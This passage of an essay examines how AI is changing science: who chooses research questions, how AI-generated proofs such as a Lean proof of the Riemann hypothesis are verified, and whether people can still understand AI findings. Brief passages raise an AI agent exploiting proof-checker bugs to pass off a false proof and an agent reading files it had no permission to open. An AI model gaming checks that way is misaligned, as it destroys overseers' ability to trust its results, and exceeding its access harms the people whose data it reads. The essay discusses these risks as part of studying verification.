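Other stand-ins for good taste have the same problem. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to judge papers and tests it partly on citations, which measure how much attention a paper gets. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a field's literature up to some date and propose five ideas, then checked whether later papers took them up. One model that beat the larger GPT-4.1 also made broader forecasts, which are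 easier to fulfil. Even a perfect score would only show that a model could predict what scientists would work on. If a field is about to spend five years on a fashionable dead end, a model that predicts this work will score higher than a scientist who would have warned against it.

### Whether only people can set the questions

This leaves evaluative taste, where many people expect the human role to survive. They argue that research is worth doing because it serves human interests, and that only people can say what their interests are, so only people can set its questions. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, similarly describes AI as a technology "designed to serve our purposes". On Avigad's view, a mathematician isn't competing with AI, just as a driver isn't competing with the car, and the only relevant questions are how people want to use AI and how they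 should use it to get what they want.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on the will. Braverman complains that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and would rather they ask what they want to make happen. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, introduced its theme as a last stronghold where mathematicians impose their will about which mathematics is interesting.

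The argument is convincing about needs. Whether a country should spend more on dementia or on childhood cancer depends on what its people value, and they have a claim to decide it even if a machine could guess their answer. AI companies have not openly claimed this role. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes its strategy as putting tools in researchers' hands, and disclaims any wish to decide which scientific problems deserve attention. (The companies do decide where to aim their own largest efforts, as OpenAI did with the Millennium problems, and what they gain by doing so is a subject for later.)

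For problems and hypotheses the argument is much weaker, because these are largely means to an end. A patient who wants to walk again has the final say on that goal, but that doesn't mean the patient should choose the operation. Similarly, a public that wants fewer malaria deaths may have no useful opinion on whether to study the parasite's genes or the mosquito's sense of smell. Which will save more children is an empirical question, and whoever forecasts best has the better claim to answer it. At the moment that is usually a scientist. Agrawal and colleagues, in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse and the choice involves trade-offs or context. That may well be true today, but they assume it in their model, so the model can't be used to predict how long it will remain true.

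Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, concede that AI may come to choose questions better than people do. They still want mathematicians to develop judgement and vision, because they think the central task is to preserve and expand people's capacity to understand mathematics. That task would remain worthwhile even if a machine had better taste. A separate worry is whether anyone can keep good taste without doing the research that formed it.

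Curiosity complicates the argument for both sides. Much of science serves only people's wish to know, and if nobody wants to know the answer to a question a machine chose, it is hard to see why people should pay to find it. But people often start to care about a question only after someone shows it to them. Nobody wondered what was inside a proton before physicists had found protons. A machine that kept finding strange things could give people new interests.

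Machines can pose questions that nobody gave them. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022) traces the idea to a 1990 system with two neural networks. One network chooses actions, each of which serves as a question about what will happen, and the other predicts the results. The first earns a reward when the second can't yet predict the result, so it moves on from actions whose results have become predictable. Such a system could get stuck on random noise, which is always unpredictable. A later measure called Bayesian surprise solves this by rewarding observations according to how much they change the system's beliefs. Static on a screen earns no reward after a while because it no longer changes those beliefs.

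Krenn and Champion propose something similar for science as a whole: expressing curiosity and novelty as goals that a computer can calculate. If this works, it is false that only people are able to set questions. But surprise is a poor guide to a question's worth. The exact number of pebbles on a particular beach would be news to everyone, but hardly anyone would pay for the count. Somebody still has to decide whether to reward surprise and how much to weigh it against usefulness. These are value judgments, even if a programmer makes them without much thought.

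### Choosing from a machine's shortlist

People could keep the final decision about which problems to pursue and still lose most of their influence over it. Suppose a foundation has money for five projects. An agent ranks 10,000 possible projects and gives the foundation's director a page on each of the top 20. She reads every page, argues with her advisers and picks five. She can explain every choice, and she could have picked any of 15,504 sets of five or sent the whole list back.

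Of the 9,995 projects that get nothing, the agent turned down 9,980 and the director turned down 15. This split alone needn't worry her, since most of the 10,000 may be hopeless, but it matters whether the agent ranked them by anything she cares about.

Suppose she would put 100 projects ahead of all the rest if she had time to read everything. If the agent shares her taste exactly, all 20 projects on the shortlist will come from those 100. If it instead ranks by a standard unrelated to hers, each place on the shortlist has about a 1% chance of going to one of the 100, and the chance that she sees none of them is about 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%. Her experience would be much the same in both cases, because she would read 20 respectable proposals and choose five for good reasons.

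She therefore has agency over which of the 20 get funded. She has agency over the foundation's direction only if different priorities on her part would have changed the shortlist. If she cares most about diseases of the poor but the agent ranks by expected citations, her priorities could change completely and she would still receive the same shortlist.

She can regain a good deal of influence by writing the criteria herself, such as telling the agent to give half the places to diseases that mainly kill people in poor countries. But she would have to know what she wants in advance, and people often find that out by seeing the options. The agent will also fill any gaps in her instructions with its own preferences. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models the context of existing research and asked which direction to pursue next. The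 models often passed over the direction the human authors took, and some of these disagreements were stable and recurred across models. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since nobody knows how the other directions would have turned out. But a director who uses such a model relies on preferences that she didn't choose, and that probably nobody else chose either.

She could also read some of the rejects. If she reads 100 at random and prefers none of them to her five, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rejects are better. Reading 100 would probably be enough to catch an agent that had thrown out an entire field she cared about. However, 3% of 9,980 is about 300 projects, so she could still miss many good ones, and she would almost certainly miss a single brilliant but unusual project.

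No director reads all 10,000 proposals carefully, so it would be unfair to compare the agent with one who does. Foundations already employ people to screen applications, and those people have their own tastes and get tired. The agent might also widen the choice for a director who now hears only from the 200 applicants who know about her foundation. AI is already used this way. In OpenAI's recap of an event on AI in science, Adam Goff of Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors, described using AI to sift through millions of ideas.

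An agent differs more from human staff when many foundations use the same one. An applicant turned down by one programme officer can try another, but if a hundred foundations rely on one model, a project that it ranks just below the cutoff may not be considered by any of them.

### Fewer topics

There is already some evidence that AI draws scientists towards the same subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later published in Nature, compared research that used AI with research that didn't. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives the main figures, from 41.3 million papers. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive nearly five times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier.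 But AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63% and reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%.

The career figures don't prove that AI caused the success, since ambitious scientists may simply be quicker to adopt it. The fall in the range of topics is also modest, but no individual scientist would notice this loss, because each of them is doing better. The first version of the paper dates from 2024, so it describes a time when AI was mostly a tool for analysing data and seldom suggested what to study.

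Evans, a co-author of the earlier paper, finds signs that the narrowing has continued. In an analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the range of ideas shrank after ChatGPT's release, and claims that something has no effect became much rarer. No model in the rating study proposed such a null hypothesis without prompting, whereas people do so more freely. Null hypotheses matter in medicine, for example, where somebody has to suggest that a popular treatment doesn't work.

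Scientists' own choices probably add to the effect. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports the study's finding that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest. If projects that suit AI go faster, scientists have a reason to pick more of them. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom 许 quotes, fears that using AI to generate ideas will concentrate research on the same popular topics.

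Newer models may suggest more varied ideas. Evans found that older models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. People can also ask for variety. OpenAI's staff told groups of agents to try diverse approaches to Navier–Stokes, which they could do because they directed all the agents at once. When scientists each consult a model separately, nobody coordinates their approaches unless the agencies that fund them do.

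## Checking results that AI produces

Someone has to verify that an answer is correct, without relying on the word of whoever produced it, no matter who chose the question. In mathematics, a computer can now do most of this verification, and the part left for people is small but hard to hand over. Most other sciences have no comparable way to check results by computer.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

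In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms (the assumptions on which mathematics rests), no matter who or what wrote the proof. Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work to write. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

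The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author intended. In *Palomar*, which announces a public registry of Lean-checked mathematics, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists three things to confirm about a Lean proof: the checker accepts it, it contains no cheats such as added axioms, and the formal statement means the same as the claim in words.

Computers can do the first two. Lean lets an author declare anything an axiom, including the theorem they set out to prove, but a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean has three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list is easy to spot.

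The third job takes a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They write in Lean that for every number *n* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, with *p* − *q* at most 2. This statement looks right but is too weak, because in Lean subtraction between natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero. So 11 − 101 is 0, and any two different primes meet the condition as long as *p* is the smaller. A short proof would pass every check but establish only that there are infinitely many primes, which has been known since Euclid.

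Some mistakes in stating a theorem are easy to notice because they make it impossible to prove. In the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the dangerous ones.

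The terms in a statement need checking too, because someone had to define each of them in Lean. Mathlib, the Lean community's library, has over 100,000 definitions, and human experts check them. When a theorem needs more than Mathlib provides, there is much more to check. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that needs over 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement uses about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Many mistakes in the definitions would make the list wrong and the theorem false, but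 the proof does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem weaker.

The formal proof that accompanies a paper sometimes doesn't cover the paper's main theorem. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a busy reader could easily assume that "comes with a Lean proof" meant that it did.

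A Lean proof can also be right while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. They also report that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof alone can still establish the theorem, but anyone who studies the written proof to learn how a fluid breaks down is reading an argument that the computer did not check.

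### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note that described the mathematics only in fragments. The proof was an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked it counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages, but chose not to publish it. A mathematician reading one page every ten minutes, eight hours every day, would have needed about fourteen years to finish it.

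Checking the Lean version took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on the same four points that Buzzard had recommended the week before:

- The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it as part of Mathlib.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
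- The code proves that statement and not a doctored version of it. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the archive.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

The last point needed several checkers because a kernel is software and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, which could take less effort than writing a true one. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but he still wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof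 that it cannot accept a false proof. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche checked the whole archive in under four minutes on a large computer.

People still had to read the statements. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that these take up two files and that the other 175,185 files support them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. The main one concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are spread out. The claim is that if the function is zero at some complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

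Even a line this short can contain a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it did not exclude 1, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

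Experts had settled Mathlib's definition before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. This is a good reason to state famous problems formally while they are still open. The archive also includes a proof of a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. The formal statements for that hypothesis are the archive's own, and they deserve closer checking because they came with the proof.

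On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check the next day. The new proof is less than a two-hundredth of the original's length, but still far too long for a person to check by reading. Rubinstein has also drafted, with AI's help, a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright.

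So the Riemann hypothesis is proved, although, as Pagel points out, no human has read the proof's 17 million lines. On the three tests for agency, the experts who vetted the statement can explain what the computers established and could have rejected a wrong version, but none of them can explain why the hypothesis is true.

### A proof that people have read

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was also proved by AI, but it had a different reception. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. It concerns formulas that take a long string of bits and output a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a formula is simple enough and its output varies a reasonable amount, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on the output.

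This matters because a formula of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading some of its input. An ordinary computer could find the most influential bit, read it, and repeat until no influential bit remained, at which point the answer would be nearly fixed. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

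In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture from its research system, which ran an unreleased Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admits that he has not yet understood the proof but gives two reasons to believe it: Lean checked it, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. Four of these experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, have written an explanation for other researchers. All four had previously proved a special case of the conjecture, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), so they were about as well prepared to read the proof as anyone.

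If the formal statement is right, the human readers add very little to the case that the conjecture is true, because human reading is less reliable than a Lean check. Aaronson had blogged in 2019 about an earlier attempt that turned out to be fallacious, and Lean would have exposed the error. But people who follow an argument also see what each condition in the theorem is for, so they are likely to notice if the formal statement is too weak or leaves out a case. Aaronson, who says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture, can ask one of the four about any step. Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet do this for the whole Riemann proof.

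Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree and ranks three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were. A result about fluids without viscosity ranked first, with both a readable proof and a Lean version, and the Riemann archive ranked last.

### Sciences without a proof checker

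In biology and most other sciences, software alone cannot verify a result, because the result depends on physical measurements as well as on reasoning. People check it in several ways that each catch different mistakes.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a drug lowers blood pressure. A reviewer could, with little effort, rerun the agent's code on the same data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. The rerun would not reveal that the agent had dropped forty patients as "outliers" before the analysis, because it would start from the same cleaned file. The reviewer would need the raw data to discover that. If the blood pressure monitors read too low after a software update in the middle of the trial, the raw data would contain the error too, and somebody would have to test a monitor to find it.

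Faulty equipment can mislead even very careful analysts. In 2011, after months of searching for a mistake, physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The main cause turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

Replication, or repeating the study from the beginning, can catch all of these errors as long as the second team doesn't use the same faulty monitors. But it costs about as much as the original study, and when a replication fails, people may argue for years about which study went wrong. AI makes rerunning code much cheaper, but it can do little to reduce the cost of recruiting another 500 patients.

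Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, describes what scientists themselves want to check. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences, and identified five dimensions of trust in their answers:

- Validation: can researchers confirm that the result is right?
- Privacy: does the agent protect confidential data, such as patients' records?
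- Objectivity: is the work free of bias, such as a search that finds only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis?
- Accountability: who has to verify the finding and stand behind it?
- Transparency: can researchers see how the agent reached its answer?

A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid and does little else. This limit seldom matters in pure mathematics, where there are no patients to harm and an author's bias doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. It matters a great deal in medicine, where an AI agent could reach the right answer about a drug after opening files it had no permission to read, and no check of the answer would reveal this.

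Several of the scientists said they check AI answers against the original publications instead of trusting summaries. This check exposes false claims about the papers an agent cites, but does not reveal relevant papers it left out. To find those, the scientist has to search the literature again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Ai2 suggests testing agents for such omissions in advance, for instance by measuring how often they overlook contradictory evidence.

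Seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys cannot show how common these habits are. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. *More Code, Less Validation* (2025), a survey of several hundred scientists who write programs, gives some reason to suspect this. The strongest predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Less experienced programmers, and those who made little use of practices such as testing and code review, also tended to report larger gains. The survey didn't measure errors, so it doesn't show that their code was worse. But a scientist who accepts 200 lines at a time probably hasn't thought hard about each one.

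### Reviewing 200 results out of 10,000

Careful checking takes time, and AI can produce results faster than people can read them. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz had started on the one for the Unique Games Conjecture and told him it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

Suppose that AI systems produce 10,000 results in some field in a year, and that its reviewers have time for 200, which they pick at random. Suppose also that 1% of the results, or 100, share a flaw, such as a statistical routine that mishandles missing data. If the reviewers recognise the flaw whenever they meet it, the chance that they find it at least once is

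$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

Real reviewers miss flaws through inattention as well as ignorance. If they catch the flaw in only half of the flawed results they read, each review has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, and the chance of finding it at least once falls to 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%. In both cases, they read on average only two of the 100 flawed results and leave the other 98 unread.

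Whether this is good enough depends on how much finding one error helps to find the rest. If all 100 wrong results used the same faulty routine, finding one may be enough, because anyone can then search the other 9,800 results for that routine. Something like this may have happened with the October release, where three papers without Lean proofs were retracted because of a sign error. If the 100 results are wrong for 100 different reasons, finding two of them doesn't help identify the other 98.

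Reviewers who sample at random, like a foundation director who reads some of the rejected proposals, learn more about the whole collection than about rare cases in it. If reviewers who never miss an error check 200 of 10,000 results and find none wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the 10,000 are wrong. This gives little assurance to a doctor who wants to rely on one particular result, because up to 150 results could still be wrong, and a single disastrous mistake would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample.

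Reviewers can improve the odds of catching such a mistake by choosing what to read, for example by starting with the results that other research builds on or that hospitals are about to use. This is probably the best use of most of their time, but they also need to check some results chosen at random, because they can't judge how reliable the rest are from results chosen for importance.

The 63% figure also depends on reviewers missing the flaw by chance, so that a second look might have caught it. If none of them can recognise that kind of flaw, they will miss it in all 200 reviews, and more reviews by the same people would not help.

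### Leaving the checking to other AI systems

The obvious response is to have AI systems read everything. Suppose an AI checker is no better than the careless human reviewers and catches only half of the flawed results it reads. Because it can read all 10,000 results, it will flag 50 of the 100 flawed ones. It will also flag some sound results. If it flags 2% of them, that adds 198 false alarms, for a total of 248 flagged results. The human reviewers can then spend their 200 reviews on these. If they recognise the flaws once they look, they will confirm about 40 flawed results, compared with two if they had chosen what to review at random.

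Some evidence suggests that AI checkers already find errors much faster than people do. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading Masullo's proof for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

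AI is well suited to finding errors because people can usually confirm an error once they know where it is. Suppose a model checks a 940-page proof and reports that the inequality on page 612 fails when *x* is negative. A mathematician can check that claim without reading the rest of the proof. But if the model reports no errors, the mathematician has no specific claim to check and must rely on the model.

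Masullo's case was also favourable because a person had written the proof, and people and AI models tend to make different mistakes. When AI both produces and checks a result, the producer and the checker may make the same mistakes. If a second AI checker missed a random half of the flawed results, the number missed by both would fall from 50 to 25. If it missed exactly the same ones as the first, the number would stay at 50. The two checkers would also agree on every result, which would look like confirmation.

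A copy of the model that produced the results is likely to be an especially poor checker. An agent will often have reviewed its work before handing it in and corrected the mistakes it could recognise, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones it can't recognise. Using another company's model should help, but how much depends on how differently the two models were trained.

The checks on the Riemann proof don't have this weakness, even though Claude wrote most of the proof and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent ran checking programs that apply fixed rules, so Claude's opinion of the proof played no part in the verdict. Sutherland and Rubinstein also published their files and scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks without an AI model. The checkers are separate programs for much the same reason that a second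 reviewer should be a different model. As Breitner explains, the hope is that a bug in one will be absent from another.

Shared errors are more of a threat in checking that formal statements and definitions mean what was intended, which Lean leaves to people. A model that misreads a conjecture may write the wrong formal statement, produce a proof that every kernel accepts, and then confirm that the statement matches the conjecture because it repeats the same misreading. This is the best reason for people to keep reading the statements and definitions, even after they stop reading the proofs.

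Outside mathematics there is often no fixed rule for checking a result, so an AI checker has to use judgement. If the producer and the checker both learned from papers that use an unsuitable statistical test, the producer may use that test and the checker may approve it. A new measurement would help more than a review by a third model, because whether a drug works, for example, does not depend on what any model learned.

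People can also look for the kinds of flaws that AI checkers miss by reviewing some of the results that the checkers passed. In the example, 50 flawed results remain among the 9,752 that the checker didn't flag. If reviewers who catch every flaw used all 200 of their reviews on a random sample of these, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one flawed result. But they would then have no reviews left for the 248 results that the checker did flag.

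## Understanding and explaining results that AI finds

A result can be shown to be true without anyone understanding it. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they have the skill to use. One sign of this skill is being able to predict roughly what will happen without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed tank will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who has memorised a table of temperatures and pressures may also know that the pressure will rise, but can't explain why or predict what would happen if the tank leaked.

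So understanding means being able to explain, use and foresee, and people can have more or less of it. Knowing that something is true requires only good grounds for belief, which can come from other people, as in Hardwig's smoking example. Within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Most people who know that the hypothesis is false also rely on other people for that knowledge.

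AI can predict results accurately without giving scientists an understanding of them. Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but does not explain the physics that makes them fold or the path they take. It works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, and AlphaFold would need measurements that nobody has to predict the shapes of proteins made from those. A biologist who understood why proteins fold would have at least some idea of what shapes to expect.

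### The argument that people cannot lose this role

Many mathematicians think that AI can't take over understanding, because human understanding is the purpose of mathematics. The topologist William Thurston gave the classic statement of this purpose in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and measured their success by whether people could think more clearly as a result. He thought it a mistake to ask instead how they prove theorems, since that question assumes that theorems are what they are trying to produce.

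One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with an enormous computer calculation, and the proof was controversial for years. Thurston thought people believed the theorem but still wanted to understand why it was true.

Thurston also thought that formal writing loses much of what mathematicians understand. A derivative, for instance, can be understood as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, or what a curve looks like under increasing magnification. He remembered learning each idea separately and working to reconcile it with the others. The differences between them start to disappear once someone writes a precise definition. By that standard, millions of lines of uncommented Lean code leave out almost everything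 a mathematician would want.

As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes, people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on geometry as an example, because he had never published a full proof of one of his main results. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the need for reliable proofs in the written record. This was a serious objection in 1994, since a field that valued insight over proof might accumulate attractive mistakes. Lean, which checks proofs by computer, has made it much less serious. Making sure that proofs are reliable, which Jaffe and Quinn put first, is now the part of the job that computers do best, so people can put more of their effort into the understanding that Thurston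 cared about.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left the field to found a machine-learning company, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that one of his best theorems was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist, and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem, and it was the solution that made his reputation. Bessis calls the axioms and proofs "official math" and the intuition behind them "secret math", and he worries that the public has only heard of official math. But inventing a good definition is also a way of making discoveries, and AI may get better at it, so his example doesn't show that secret math is safe from AI.

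Etingof and Gerovitch distinguish four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's minds. They consider only the cultural function "irreducibly human". They argue that even if AI made most of the discoveries, people would still have to interpret them and pass them on.

Professional bodies take a similar view. More than 300 people attended a Royal Society meeting on AI and mathematics on 29 October 2026. Its summary, quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), lists "the continuing importance of human understanding" among the subjects discussed. Ben Green, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. In a report published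 the same month, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences said that developing mathematical understanding is one of several human contributions that will "remain essential" (quoted in Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). This view may be correct, but mathematicians have an obvious interest in believing it.

A machine can't understand something for a person, just as it can't exercise for them. So if science exists to give people understanding, it will always need people to learn what it finds. But it might need them only as students, and they may not make the effort, as people often don't with exercise.

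Not everyone accepts that understanding is the goal. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians agree on what their value to society is, or on whether their role is to foster understanding or to discover new mathematics. The case for making understanding the goal is even weaker outside mathematics. For example, patients had no reason to object when doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked.

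### Scientists who only interpret

Ted Chiang imagined a world in which the only role left for human scientists is to understand what others have discovered. His very short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, which Nature published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Some people have become "metahumans", with minds far beyond the ordinary, and they exchange their findings directly from brain to brain. Nobody has sent the journal a report of original research for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret the metahumans' work instead, studying translations of their writings and taking apart their inventions to find out how they work.

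The editorial is optimistic about this because human researchers might spot applications that the metahumans have overlooked, and because ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible. Yet the human scientists have lost most of their agency. Their choices affect what other humans believe about the metahumans' discoveries, but not what the metahumans study next, and research would continue as before if they stopped interpreting it.

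In the shorter summary of their essay, Etingof and Gerovitch argue that people will remain contributors as well as readers, because any library of results is finite and mathematics is infinite. There will always be something left to discover, but if an AI system could find any particular result sooner and more cheaply, people would be contributing only results that nobody had yet asked it for.

The comparison with Chiang's story is also too pessimistic in one respect, because the metahumans show little interest in explaining themselves, whereas AI companies train their models to answer questions. Whether people come to understand more than a little of what an AI has learned therefore depends on how much of it they can be taught.

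### What chess and Go players learned from machines

The most direct evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas in the program that people didn't have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the paper (2023) names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

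Schut and colleagues began by finding the ideas. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that consistently distinguished them. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero through examples, and only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than grandmasters' games did.

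Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

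In one puzzle, the natural move was to put a bishop on a good square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to a square where a black pawn could force it back to the good one. Although the bishop ends up on the same square, the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, so White can sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster missed the idea at first, but could explain why it was clever after seeing the solution. The grandmaster then solved two out of four new puzzles for the same concept, up from none out of four before.

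The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The test for teachability also removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Many of those may have been worthless, but the experiment can show only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, not most of them. Nobody put the concepts into words, either. By de Regt's standard, the grandmasters got better at using and foreseeing, and could explain particular moves, but they couldn't have told a pupil the general idea.

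Go provides much more data. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and superhuman programs began to spread.

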